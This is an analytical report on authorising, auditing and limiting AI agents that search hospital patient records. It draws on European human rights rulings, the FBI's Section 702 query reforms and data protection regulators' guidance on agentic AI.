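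Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, disputes the second step instead. On his account, people lose privacy when someone or something else gains knowledge of them. A machine can do this without consciousness if it forms reliable beliefs about a person, and it can then act on those beliefs in ways that affect the person's opportunities. He argues only that machines can reduce privacy, and leaves open when this wrongs anyone.

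Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, argues that machine analysis breaches privacy whether or not the machine understands what it analyses. A machine that understands breaches privacy as a human reader would, and one that does not needs a human to complete the analysis, who then breaches privacy. The second half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because the human sees only what the machine picked out, so it doesn't show a breach for the people whose records the machine passed over. The first half matters more for present-day agents, because an agent that can tell from a discharge letter whether anyone arranged another blood test understands the letter well enough to affect the patient.

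The applicants in *Big Brother Watch* compared the government's store of intercepted communications to a "well organised and indexed library" (para. 278). They argued that advances in machine learning could make storage and processing highly intrusive even if nobody ever looked at a message. The court accepted that storage and automated processing are already intrusive (para. 330), but it did not consider whether software could replace the analyst.

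A rule that counts only human viewing could also let an organization deny searches made by its agent. *Surveillance by Algorithm* (Schneier, 2014) describes how the NSA treated data as "collected" only once a person had looked at it, which allowed the director of national intelligence to deny collecting data on millions of Americans. A hospital with the same rule could let an agent read every file it holds and report that nobody had opened any of them.

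Most agents would cause a meaningful interference even under the British government's test. The government accepted that such an interference occurred once a message entered an index from which an analyst could choose items, whether or not anyone chose it. Agents commonly leave a transcript of the rows they retrieved, which staff can open.

### A reader that forgets

The best recent defence of machine reading is that, although a machine can learn private facts, we can try to control what it keeps and reveals. A doctor who has read a file cannot decide to forget it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that an artificial agent, by contrast, can credibly commit to forgetting if it runs in a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read, and it can produce signed proof of which program ran there.

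*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two people who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Both send their figures to a model that may answer only "first" or "second" and retains nothing afterwards. This was only partly achievable when the paper was written, in January 2025. The secure mode of the leading AI chips could not guarantee that nothing stayed in memory, so operators might have to switch the power off and on between tasks.

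Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version. The model reads the records inside the sealed environment, a second model checks its answer for anything the data owner has marked as sensitive, and the answer is rewritten if necessary before it leaves. They report negligible leakage, including under hostile queries. The tests used small models and public text, such as a collection of 1,000 passages. They did not cover attacks on the hardware itself, which Schlegel and Sun note have succeeded against such environments before.

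In their design, the model goes through the entire collection in the same order for every query, because an outsider who sees which records a search touches can guess what it was about. People who think machine reading is harmless will see this as a clear gain for privacy, but others will object that every patient's record gets read for every question. With one full pass per query, the health service's 40,000 daily queries would mean 80 billion record readings a day, although the service could reduce the number by answering queries in batches.

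A narrow answer also helps some patients more than others. It must identify the patients with forgotten results, because the health service has to know who they are. It benefits the other patients, whose records the model reads but does not retain.

For an agent with ordinary memory and tools, the second position is more convincing, because such an agent can act on what it reads and pass it on. The reading stage should therefore begin when content reaches the model. An organisation has a good case for lighter safeguards at that stage if it can prove that its model does not retain what it reads and can report only a narrow answer. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the court for no longer treating access to data as "a separate and further interference". Whether or not that criticism is right, a deployer should keep a separate check on reading, because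 software can so easily move from one stage to the other.

The connector can restore much of the barrier that GCHQ had. For structured data such as laboratory results, it can first return only the number of matches, then release the necessary fields if the search is within its limits. This works less well for free text, because a model must often read a letter to determine whether it mentions a follow-up.

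### What counts as a selector when an agent searches by meaning

A strong selector, such as a name or patient number, is easy to spot in a keyword search. Many agents search by meaning instead. Software turns each record and each query into a list of numbers that represents its content, then returns the records whose numbers are closest to the query's. Unless someone sets a minimum similarity, the search always returns somebody's record, even if none is relevant.

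A search by meaning can also single out a person without naming anyone. In an example from Duddu and He, a physician asks which record describes chest pain that comes on with exertion and eases with rest, along with slightly raised troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The query contains no identifier but is meant to find one record. A dishonest operator could search for a neighbour's record in the same way.

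British analysts had to justify both strong selectors and "complex queries", which searched by criteria (para. 291). But the court required a separate check beforehand only for selectors linked to identifiable individuals. Agents need a broader rule, under which a query counts as a named-person search if it contains an identifier, describes a particular person, or would return fewer than, say, five people. The connector can apply the last test by counting matches before it releases any of them. The rule will flag some legitimate searches, such as one for a rare disease that may find only three patients. It will also miss an operator who widens a query to bring in a few extra people, so a review that compares queries with one another is also needed.

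A search by criteria can also lead the agent to open one person's file. Suppose a pattern search finds 300 patients with high potassium, and the agent then looks up one of them by patient number to check for a repeat test. That second query is a named-person search, even though no human chose the patient, and should be counted among the health service's 400 a day. The service can avoid many of these lookups by having the database check for repeat tests in the original query.

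Müller argues that when data mining flags someone as a suspect, the flag alone is not sufficient legal grounds for breaching that person's privacy. In a hospital, whether a flag justifies opening a patient's file depends on the reason for the flag. A dangerously high test result with no repeat test is a medical reason to open the file, and the patient stands to benefit. A model's estimate that someone resembles patients who miss appointments is a much weaker reason. The agent should therefore state in its request which criterion led it to the patient, so that the reviewer can judge whether that criterion justifies opening the file, as well as whether the patient meets it.

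### Which law binds whom

Most organisations that deploy agents are companies or public services, so they answer mainly to laws other than the court's rules on bulk interception.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including their public hospitals. States must also protect people's privacy from private companies, which the Convention does not bind directly. Its privacy protections apply well beyond surveillance. In 2008 the court found that Finland had violated Article 8 because a public hospital had failed to protect the records of a nurse with HIV from unauthorised access.

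The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies and most public bodies. The police have separate rules, and national security is excluded. The United Kingdom has its own version. The regulation defines processing as operations on personal data "whether or not by automated means", including retrieval and consultation. An agent that reads a patient's record is therefore processing personal data even if no human sees it. Open Rights Group made the same point against Omand. This means the law applies, but it doesn't establish how serious the intrusion is. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, but it does not generally require an independent body to approve a search in advance, which the court required for bulk interception.

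The EU's AI Act binds those who develop AI systems and those who use them professionally, but it also excludes national security. It has been in force since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, starting with bans on certain uses in February 2025. An agent that looks for missed test results could fall under the stricter rules for high-risk systems if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. Under the original text, the rules for many high-risk uses start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a deployer should confirm which date currently applies.

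In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. A company that runs an agent on a hospital's records would normally be such a contractor. Many fitness apps fall outside the rules. Under HIPAA, examining or analysing records within an organisation is a "use" of them, even when software does it. HIPAA generally limits uses to the minimum necessary, but not when a provider requests records for treatment. A search for missed results may fall partly within that exception, which makes the hospital's own limits on the agent more important.

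## What happened when FBI searches had to be justified, approved and audited

Between 2019 and 2024, the FBI began requiring its staff to give reasons for many of their searches of intercepted communications, get approval for the riskier ones and submit to audits afterwards. American judges, officials and lawmakers pushed for these changes, which resemble the European court's end-to-end safeguards. They are the best-documented trial of such safeguards on human searchers. The fullest account is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the US Department of Justice (DOJ) watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

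The FBI searched communications collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 provision that let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Agencies could not target a "US person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident, but they also collected messages between targets and Americans. A US-person query searches this material using an American's name, phone number or other identifier. It is the FBI's equivalent of the health service's named-person search.

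### The query standard and batch jobs

Every query has to meet a three-part standard. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence information, must have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to find it, and must design the query so that it doesn't return other material unnecessarily. If the FBI suspected a man of spying, a search for his email address would probably meet the standard, but a search for everyone who attended a conference with him probably wouldn't, because the FBI would have no specific facts about most of them.

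A feature called a batch job let FBI staff run a long list of search terms under one justification, and until June 2021 they could do this without a lawyer's approval. Because the standard for searches applies to each term separately, one bad decision about a list could produce thousands of improper searches. Staff used batch jobs to search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

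The DOJ's National Security Division, which audits the FBI's queries, noticed more improper ones from about 2016. In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the FBI's search rules every year, found that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The court also criticised the FBI for not recording why its staff searched for Americans, when the CIA and the NSA already recorded their reasons.

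### Written reasons and an audit office, 2019–2020

In 2019 the FBI began requiring a written justification for each US-person query before the user could see the results. But users could choose a reason from a drop-down menu, and the surveillance court doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts. In autumn 2021 the FBI made users write the reason in their own words. Some then found ways to open the results without entering a reason, so since September 2023 users have had to give one before the query runs.

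The share of audited queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024. The Inspector General concluded that requiring written reasons probably contributed to the decline, because it made people think about the standard and gave auditors something to check. But the FBI introduced so many reforms in a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single one.

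The FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing in October 2020. Its first audit found that 82% of a sample of queries from the year ending in March 2021 met the standard, and its second put the figure at 96% for the nine months ending in March 2022. The office also built a dashboard that shows managers their staff's queries in near real time. The Inspector General judged the office's work useful but found it badly understaffed. The office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts empty. In 2025 the FBI moved the office into another division and abolished the post of the senior official who had led it.

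### Opt-in searching and prior approval, 2021–2022

Before mid-2021, a search of the FBI's main databases included Section 702 material unless the user excluded it. Many people therefore searched intercepted messages without intending to or even knowing it. The FBI reversed this default in June and August 2021. According to the Inspector General, the change eliminated most of the improper queries that staff had run by accident.

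Also in June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for any batch job of 100 or more queries, and in September 2023 it extended this to all batch jobs. Auditors had found tens of thousands of improper batch queries from 2019 to 2021. Since September 2023 they have found two that failed the standard. Staff ran five batch jobs between March and May 2025, compared with 51 in the same months of 2022.

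In March 2022 the FBI began requiring prior approval for sensitive searches. The Deputy Director, the FBI's second-in-command, must approve searches about politicians or journalists, and a lawyer must approve those about religious organisations. In the year after April 2024, auditors found no sensitive search that failed the standard, although nine lacked approval. Paul Abbate, who was Deputy Director until January 2025, said he also asked whether a less intrusive method would work, and had refused several requests. Nobody can check how strict he was, because the FBI keeps no record of refusals. It rejected the Inspector General's recommendation to start keeping one.

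### Penalties in 2023 and a new law in 2024

In June 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for negligent queries. After a first case, the employee loses access until they have retrained. After a second, a lawyer must approve all their queries for at least two weeks. A third leads to a review of whether they should have access. Suspected deliberate or reckless misuse goes to the FBI's disciplinary investigators. By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. In one, an employee had labelled an American's identifier as foreign to see the results without writing a justification. The Inspector General thought the penalties had probably improved compliance, but could not tell whether requiring the heads of field offices to hold compliance meetings twice a year had any effect.

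The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 put many of these rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every US-person query in advance, except in emergencies that risked death or serious injury. The FBI chose to let only lawyers give this approval. The DOJ had to audit, within 180 days, every query the FBI identified as a US-person query. The act banned almost all searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and DOJ officials said this had effectively ended a common type of violation. In the following year, more than 99% of the audited US-person queries met the standard, which the National Security Division attributed partly to prior approval.

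### Two ways of counting

The number of US-person queries fell sharply over this period, but public debate mixes figures from two counting methods. The FBI first counted every search. It later began counting each search term once, however many times staff ran it. The table gives both counts for years running from December to November.

| Year | Every search | Each term once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 852,894 |
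| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

The figures in the middle column come from *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by writers from the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for court warrants. Comparing 3.4 million with 57,094 exaggerates the fall, but the newer method alone still shows a drop of more than 99% between 2021 and 2024. The peak was unusual because batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of that year's increase. The steep decline began when the FBI changed the default, so many of the earlier searches were probably run on intercepted messages unintentionally. The FBI reported the 2025 increase in a letter to Congress but did not explain it, according to The Record.

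### What the compliance rates measure

The Inspector General reported a compliance rate of 98.6% for the year from 20 April 2024. The National Security Division had reviewed about 9,089 US-person queries, a figure that may include repeats, and found that 127 broke the rules. Sixty-eight failed the query standard itself. Of these, 37 had a mistyped search term, and 13 were too broad, usually because the user had left out a lawyer-approved limit, such as a restriction to certain types of case. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search. Most of the other violations were missing approvals. A later government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), gives a rate of 98.9%.

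Both rates cover only the queries that the FBI itself identified as US-person queries. The auditors work from logs that the FBI sends them and cannot log in to its search systems themselves. They also sampled queries labelled as foreign and found 66 that were about Americans, or 0.6% of the sample. That error rate is small, but a mislabelled query can escape both the approval and the full audit.

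### The filter that nobody counted

The "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main search system created a larger gap. A user viewing a foreign target's communications could choose a name from a list of people in contact with that target and read only the messages involving that person. This was a search for an individual, but the system treated it as sorting results, so it required no reason or approval and kept no record to audit.

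The National Security Division noticed the problem around August 2024, told the surveillance court, and eventually decided that each use of the filter was a query. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025 and switched it back on later that year, with logging and the usual prompts. This change could explain part of the increase in the 2025 count, since searches made with the filter now count as queries.

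The Division thought that most of the unrecorded searches would have met the query standard, because the filter only narrowed a search that should already have met that standard. This is plausible, but a good reason to read a foreign official's messages does not always justify picking out those from his American cousin. Unrecorded searches for Americans would also have broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping, whatever their purpose.

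Nobody can now work out how many of these searches there were. If staff had used the filter to single out Americans 1,000 times without approval during the audited year, the overall compliance rate would have been about 89% instead of 98.6%, and with 9,000 uses it would have been just under 50%. Both counts are hypothetical, and the real one could be much smaller. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified in January that the true number of searches may be much higher than the official one. The official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums, and the compliance rates apply only to recorded queries.

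### Audit fatigue and missed threats

Several FBI and DOJ officials worried that staff had become too cautious and might miss threats. They blamed the paperwork, fear of the penalties (which some employees called "FISA jail") and "audit fatigue". Two offices each reviewed every US-person query, and either could question the employee about it. Some requests for sensitive searches waited weeks or months for approval.

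There is little evidence for this worry. None of the people the Inspector General interviewed who ran queries said they held back from running them, though they had heard of colleagues who did. Neither the FBI nor the DOJ had analysed why the number of queries fell. One medium-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 queries since June 2023, even those about foreigners. Its staff said that the lawyers could handle the workload and that employees liked the protection of a written record.

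The share of US-person queries that returned any Section 702 material fell from 38% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. That is roughly 2,100 successful queries in each year, even though the FBI ran about 1,900 more searches in 2025. This suggests that staff were not missing much in 2024, but it is not conclusive, because an empty result can be useful if it rules out a connection, and one missed attack would matter more than thousands of fruitless searches.

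### The argument for court warrants

The Brennan Center argues that the FBI should not approve its own searches, because the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral judge to decide before the government looks for an American's messages. It cites a 2019 appeals court ruling that such a query is a separate event under the amendment from the original collection. A lower court then found the searches in that case unconstitutional. The Center adds that the number of queries, now a few thousand a year, would not overwhelm the courts, as the government once argued it would. Warrants could also reduce audit fatigue, since a judge would refuse weak applications.

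Opponents of a warrant requirement say the government does not need a warrant to read information it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a query to an FBI investigator obtaining a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the surveillance court has repeatedly declined to treat queries as separate searches under the Fourth Amendment. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212–212 vote.

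Warrants would provide a more independent check than approval by the FBI's own lawyers, and the Brennan Center is right that a low number of searches makes them more practical. But a warrant requirement would not have caught the searches made with the filter. If the system doesn't classify a search as a query, nobody will apply for a warrant, just as nobody asked for a lawyer's approval.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

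Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Collection continues under existing court orders until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Supporters in both parties want to revive the law through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The legal duty to audit every US-person query had already ended by 20 April 2026, although the Inspector General had recommended that the National Security Division continue these audits.

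### What carries over to AI agents

The biggest difference is scale. The health service's agents run 40,000 queries a day and pass the FBI's 2025 total of 7,413 in about four and a half hours. Their 400 named-person searches a day come to 146,000 a year, roughly 20 times the FBI's total, though the FBI's total leaves out repeats. People cannot audit all of these queries, so they will have to review samples and let software check the rest.

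Changing the default should work at any scale. An agent that looks for missed blood tests should not be able to reach psychiatric notes unless someone deliberately includes them in the task. The rule for batch jobs should also apply to agents, because an agent may run the same type of query thousands of times. If it uses the wrong definition of a repeat test, every search of that type will be wrong, so someone should check the query before the agent uses it widely.

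Software could also prevent many of the mistakes that FBI staff still make. Of the 68 queries that failed the standard, 37 contained typing errors and another 12 left out a limit that a lawyer had approved. A connector can compare each query with the approved version and block it if the two differ.

Written reasons are less useful when an agent writes them. Having to write a reason makes a person stop and think, whereas a language model can produce a convincing one for almost any query. The agent's explanation is still worth recording, but the connector should check the query against the purpose in the authorisation, which the agent cannot edit. Penalties do not apply directly to an agent, since it has no career to protect, but they can still influence its operator. The organisation can also suspend the agent's access.

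The staff who use and review agents may suffer from audit fatigue, even though the agents won't. If two offices question every search, clinicians may stop using the agent, and some forgotten test results will go unnoticed. The health service should therefore track how many useful searches its checks delay or block, as well as how many bad ones they stop.

The filter illustrates a risk of giving an agent several tools. The agent may be able to reopen saved results, sort a downloaded table or ask another agent for a record, and each of these can reveal a patient's details without a new database query. The National Security Division has found features like the filter by watching FBI staff at work. A hospital can similarly compare a few complete agent transcripts with the query log and look for patient records that the log doesn't account for.

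## Authorising a deployment, its tasks and searches about named people

The health service's agents run far too many queries for a person to approve each one, the way lawyers approved each of the FBI's searches about Americans. People therefore have to make most decisions in advance and for many queries at once.

### Three levels of decision

An organisation can decide whether to authorise the deployment as a whole, each type of task within it, and each search about a named person. For the health service, the deployment is the use of agents to find forgotten test results. One type of task is looking for high potassium results with no repeat test. The table shows one way to divide the work.

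| | Deployment | Type of task | Named-person search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A panel that the project team does not control | A senior clinician and a database specialist from outside the team | Software in routine cases, a trained approver in the rest |
| On what information | Purpose, stores, fields, model, tools, expected benefit and alternatives | The exact query, a trial run and the number of patients it returns | The criterion that led to the patient, the fields requested and the reason |
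| For how long | Six months | Until the deployment expires, or less | One search, within 24 hours |
| What forces a new decision | A new purpose, data source, tool or model version | A changed threshold, definition or field, or far more matches than in the trial | A different patient, more fields or a second look |

The European Court of Human Rights noted that a Swedish interception permit could last at most six months and that each extension required a fresh examination (para. 35 of the Swedish judgment). Six months isn't necessarily the right period for a hospital, where a first deployment might be authorised for three months.

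A new purpose needs a new decision even if the data and software stay the same. An agent that finds patients with no repeat test can also list patients who keep missing appointments, and a manager may want that list for other reasons. In *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, includes such "function creep" among the risks of agents and advises organisations to ringfence the information and systems that an agent may access for a specific purpose.

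A new tool can matter as much as a new data source. In *Agentic artificial intelligence*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) suggests starting with the "rule of 2", which comes from browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should never be able to do all three of the following: take in material from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The health service's agents already read letters from outside and patients' records, so giving them a tool to book blood tests on their own would break the rule.

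A new model version is harder to handle because it may behave differently even when nothing else has changed. *Agent-Based Artificial Intelligence from a Data Protection Perspective* (2026), another English translation of the AEPD's guide, recommends that organisations control when each update goes into use. It also recommends "golden" tests, which compare a system's results with ones known to be correct. If every update had to go to the full panel, staff would put off updates, including those that fix security flaws. A technical lead could instead rerun the tests, record the decision, and go back to the panel only if the new version takes more data or makes different mistakes.

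Nobody can tell that a tool is new without a list of the existing ones, so the Council of Europe's draft guidelines of August 2026 call for an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*.

Trials on real records need authorisation too. The Swedish agency needed a permit even for "development activities", in which it studied signals traffic and improved its technology without producing intelligence reports (paras 24 and 30).

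### A specimen authorisation

The following authorisation would suit the health service. Everything in it is invented, including the trial figures.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find adult patients with a blood result outside the listed limits in the past 90 days and no repeat test or appointment since, so that a nurse can arrange follow-up. |
| Stores and fields | Laboratory database: patient number, age, test, result, date and ward. Appointment system: patient number, clinic, date and attendance. Letters: only those written after the abnormal result, for patients whom a laboratory query has flagged. |
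| Categories of query | Pattern searches from the approved list. Named-person searches by patient number, within 24 hours of the query that flagged the patient. No searches by name, address, ethnicity, religion or personal description. |
| Excluded records | Psychiatric, sexual health and genetic records. For employees and patients with a protected address, the agent may flag a result, but only a nurse may open the file. |
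| Output | A daily list for the follow-up nurses, with patient number, test, result, date and reason for flagging. No bookings, messages, changes to records or notes saved to memory. |
| Model and tools | The model version tested in November 2026 and one read-only connector. The supplier may not keep the data or train on it. |
| Why a less intrusive method would not do | A fixed report on laboratory and appointment data misses follow-up that a doctor arranged by letter. On 1,000 old cases, the report wrongly listed 300 patients and the agent wrongly listed 40. |
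| Start and expiry | 1 January to 30 June 2027. |

The panel should question most closely whether a less intrusive method would work. Swedish law allowed a permit only if the agency could not achieve its purpose with less interference and the expected information was clearly worth more than the intrusion (para. 31). A fixed report is less intrusive because it needs no agent and nobody has to read a letter. If the report had wrongly listed only 50 patients in the trial, the panel should probably have refused the agent, because nurses could have checked the few extra names themselves. The AEPD makes a similar point about checking whether an employee is on a guest list, where asking the organiser about that one person exposes less than downloading the whole list.

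The specimen also does not allow the exploratory queries that agents use to learn how a database is organised, so the health service would have to give its agents a written description of the tables, with made-up sample rows.

### Independence inside a hospital or company

All staff in a hospital ultimately answer to the same board, so the European court's requirement that authorisers be independent of the executive does not translate directly. Their independence there depends on practical matters, such as who appoints them, whether the people who want the agent can remove them, and whether a refusal is final.

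It would be better for the data protection officer to write an opinion that the panel has to answer than to decide what the agent may search. The GDPR requires public bodies and many companies to appoint an officer, and forbids them to tell the officer how to do the job or to dismiss the officer for doing it. That independence could help in making the decision, but the officer's role is to advise and monitor. An officer who decided what the agent may search would later have to check that decision, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that setting the purposes and methods of data processing can create a conflict of interest for the officer.

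An ethics or data access committee can refuse a project without having to supervise it later, and it can include patients and outsiders. But it may meet only once a month, the hospital usually picks its members, and it knows mainly what the applicant tells it. An outside body would be more independent, but few exist for this purpose, and one that has never seen the hospital's databases may not notice when an applicant asks for too many fields.

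One way to combine the two is the Swedish signals agency's former internal Privacy Protection Council. The government appointed its members, and it could take concerns to the outside inspectorate as well as to the agency's managers (para. 55). A regional health authority could likewise appoint half of a hospital's panel for fixed terms and hear from the members directly if managers overrode them. A small clinic could share a panel with its neighbours.

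The European court accepted an internal check for named-person searches, so the approver could be a records officer who does not report to the project's manager. An outside approver would be more independent, but one more person would then have access to medical details.

### The Swedish court and health-data committees

Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court is a good model for deciding whether to authorise a deployment. At the time of the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 judgment, it had a permanent judge as president, one or two vice-presidents with experience as judges, and two to six expert members. The agency's application had to state the need for the intelligence, the cables or other bearers, the selectors or categories of selectors, and the duration. A privacy protection representative, who was a current or former judge or a lawyer, attended the hearing, read the whole file and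 could make statements. The representative spoke for people's privacy in general, not for any one person (paras 30–34). The European Court concluded that this procedure did much to limit the risk of disproportionate harm (para. 368).

The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that the Swedish court might struggle to assess proportionality when an application gave only categories of selectors or listed several thousand of them (para. 301). Swedish law allowed selectors for a specific person only when they were of "exceptional importance", but the European Court received no explanation of how the Swedish court applied this test (para. 300). The Swedish court had never held a public hearing and all its decisions were confidential (para. 297), so outsiders could not tell how strict the test was in practice.

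Health-data committees are more open. In England and Wales, the Confidentiality Advisory Group considers requests to use confidential patient information without consent for purposes beyond a patient's own care, such as research. It includes lay members, and the authorities publish registers of approved applications. The group only advises, and the Health Research Authority or the health secretary decides. The EU is setting up health data access bodies with the power to issue permits for research and other secondary uses, but most of the permit rules will not apply until 2029.

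Neither kind of body would normally consider the health service's project, because following up a patient's own test result is part of that patient's care. The health service therefore has to create its own panel. Like the Swedish court, the panel should have the power to refuse and a privacy representative whose job is to look for objections. It should also include lay members and publish its decisions, as the health committees do. A hospital has no need for secrecy, so it can publish almost all of an authorisation.

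### What an impact assessment adds and lacks

The GDPR requires organisations to complete a written data protection impact assessment before they start risky processing. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and identify the risks to people and the measures against them. Large-scale processing of health data always requires one. The AEPD says that an organisation adding an agent must repeat its risk management and review any existing assessment, although adding an agent does not by itself make an assessment compulsory in every case. The British regulator wants organisations to update their templates to cover greater autonomy and the inference of sensitive facts, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

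For the assessment, the project team must consider the risks to patients as well as to the hospital, and seek the data protection officer's advice. But the organisation that wants the agent also writes the assessment and decides whether it is good enough. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, and has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The assessment has no expiry date and covers the processing in general, not a particular query or patient. It is therefore useful evidence for the panel but can't replace the panel's decision.

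### What regulators have said about agents

Data protection authorities have published a good deal about agents since 2025, mostly advice. Their most common concern is scope. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that organisations might define purposes too broadly in order to accommodate general-purpose agents, or connect agents to databases their tasks do not require. A month later, the Dutch authority warned about highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

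Ireland's Data Protection Commission has raised a problem that a purpose statement does not solve. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, points out that when someone connects an agent to a mailbox, the agent can also read messages from people who are unlikely to know it exists. Hospital letters likewise mention relatives and carers who are not patients. After the Commission intervened, several technology companies dropped plans to train models on private messages obtained through agents. The specimen's ban on training by the supplier guards against the same risk.

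The authorities also insist that an organisation remains responsible for what its agent does. The Council of Europe's draft applies this to approvals. Rijo reports that before an agent takes an action with significant or irreversible effects, the draft requires the human reviewer to have real authority to pause, override or reverse it.

Little of this creates new legal duties. The ICO said that its report was not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The Council of Europe's committee planned to adopt its guidelines in November 2026, but the draft only interprets an existing treaty. A hospital that sets up an independent panel would go further than either document requires.

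### The approval load

An approver needs about five minutes to read the reason for a request, compare it with the authorisation and look at the result that flagged the patient. The 400 named-person searches a day therefore take about 33 hours to approve. Because the agents also run at weekends, this comes to 233 hours a week, or nearly seven full-time staff on a 35-hour week, which the health service could just about afford. It could not afford to approve all 40,000 queries a day, which would take about 3,330 hours a day and require some 670 staff.

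Requiring approval can also delay urgent searches. If approvers work only in the daytime, a search that an agent requests at six in the evening waits until morning, but a patient with a dangerous potassium level may need attention sooner. Sweden let its signals agency issue its own permit in urgent cases. The agency had to tell the court immediately, and the court could amend or revoke the permit (para. 33). If the court did so, the agency had to destroy whatever it had collected without valid permission (para. 39). A hospital could let the doctor on call approve an urgent search and have an approver check it the next morning. If the approver disagreed, the hospital could delete the agent's copy of the file, but it would have to keep a record of any treatment that followed.

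### Four ways to reduce the load

The natural solution for pattern searches is to approve each category rather than each search. If the 39,600 daily pattern searches fall into 30 categories and each approval takes two hours, approving them all takes 60 hours every six months. But each category then covers about 1,300 searches a day, so any mistake the approvers miss is repeated many times. Approval by category also fails if the categories are vague, and it can't detect harm that arises only when someone combines the results of two approved searches.

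Software can apply fixed rules to searches about named people. For example, it could approve a request automatically if an approved query flagged the patient within the past 24 hours and the agent asks only for letters written since the abnormal result. The software checks these conditions against the database, so the agent can't get approval through persuasion. A dishonest operator might still satisfy the rule, for instance by choosing a neighbour who has an overdue test. Meeting the rule also doesn't show that opening the letters is necessary, because a nurse may have phoned the patient that morning.

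A second AI model could assess requests that are too varied for fixed rules. The AEPD argues that an organisation that automates its data processing must automate supervision to at least the same extent, and its president, Lorenzo Cotino, made a similar argument in May 2026 (apd.cat, *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control*, 2026). But the second model may miss the same problems as the first, and planted text that misleads one may mislead the other. The second model should therefore be given the query and the authorisation, but not the patient's letters or the agent's argument for opening them.

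False alarms are the other problem. Suppose 20 of the 40,000 daily queries are improper, and the checker catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. Reviewers will then get about 418 queries a day, which will take them almost 35 hours to review, and only about one in 23 will be improper. Reviewers who see so few real problems will soon expect every alert to be false.

The health service could also require human approval only for sensitive groups, such as its own employees, public figures and patients with protected addresses. Reviewers could then focus on the patients who attract the most curiosity or face the most danger. This does little for ordinary patients, though, and an operator may well want to look up a former partner who is not on the list. The list is also sensitive because it shows who has something to fear. Slow approvals could also make the patients on it wait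 longest for their missed results.

It works best to have the panel approve the types of pattern search and fixed rules clear most of the named-person searches. If the rules clear 340 of the 400, reviewing the other 60, including all those about sensitive groups, takes five hours a day. One full-time approver could handle this, with cover for holidays. A second model can add a warning to a request or send it to the approver, but it should not approve anything that the rules have not cleared.

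### Approval without scrutiny

An approver who handles even 60 requests a day can get into the habit of clicking "approve". If nearly every request is sound, accepting them all will almost always be right, so the approver has little reason to look closely at the next one. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation, which researchers call automation bias. *Agent-Based Artificial Intelligence from a Data Protection Perspective* lists what approvers need to resist this: authority to change the outcome, training, freedom from pressure, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. For decisions that could seriously affect people, the AEPD suggests a second approver. That would double the review time from five hours to ten, and each approver might rely on the other to read the request properly.

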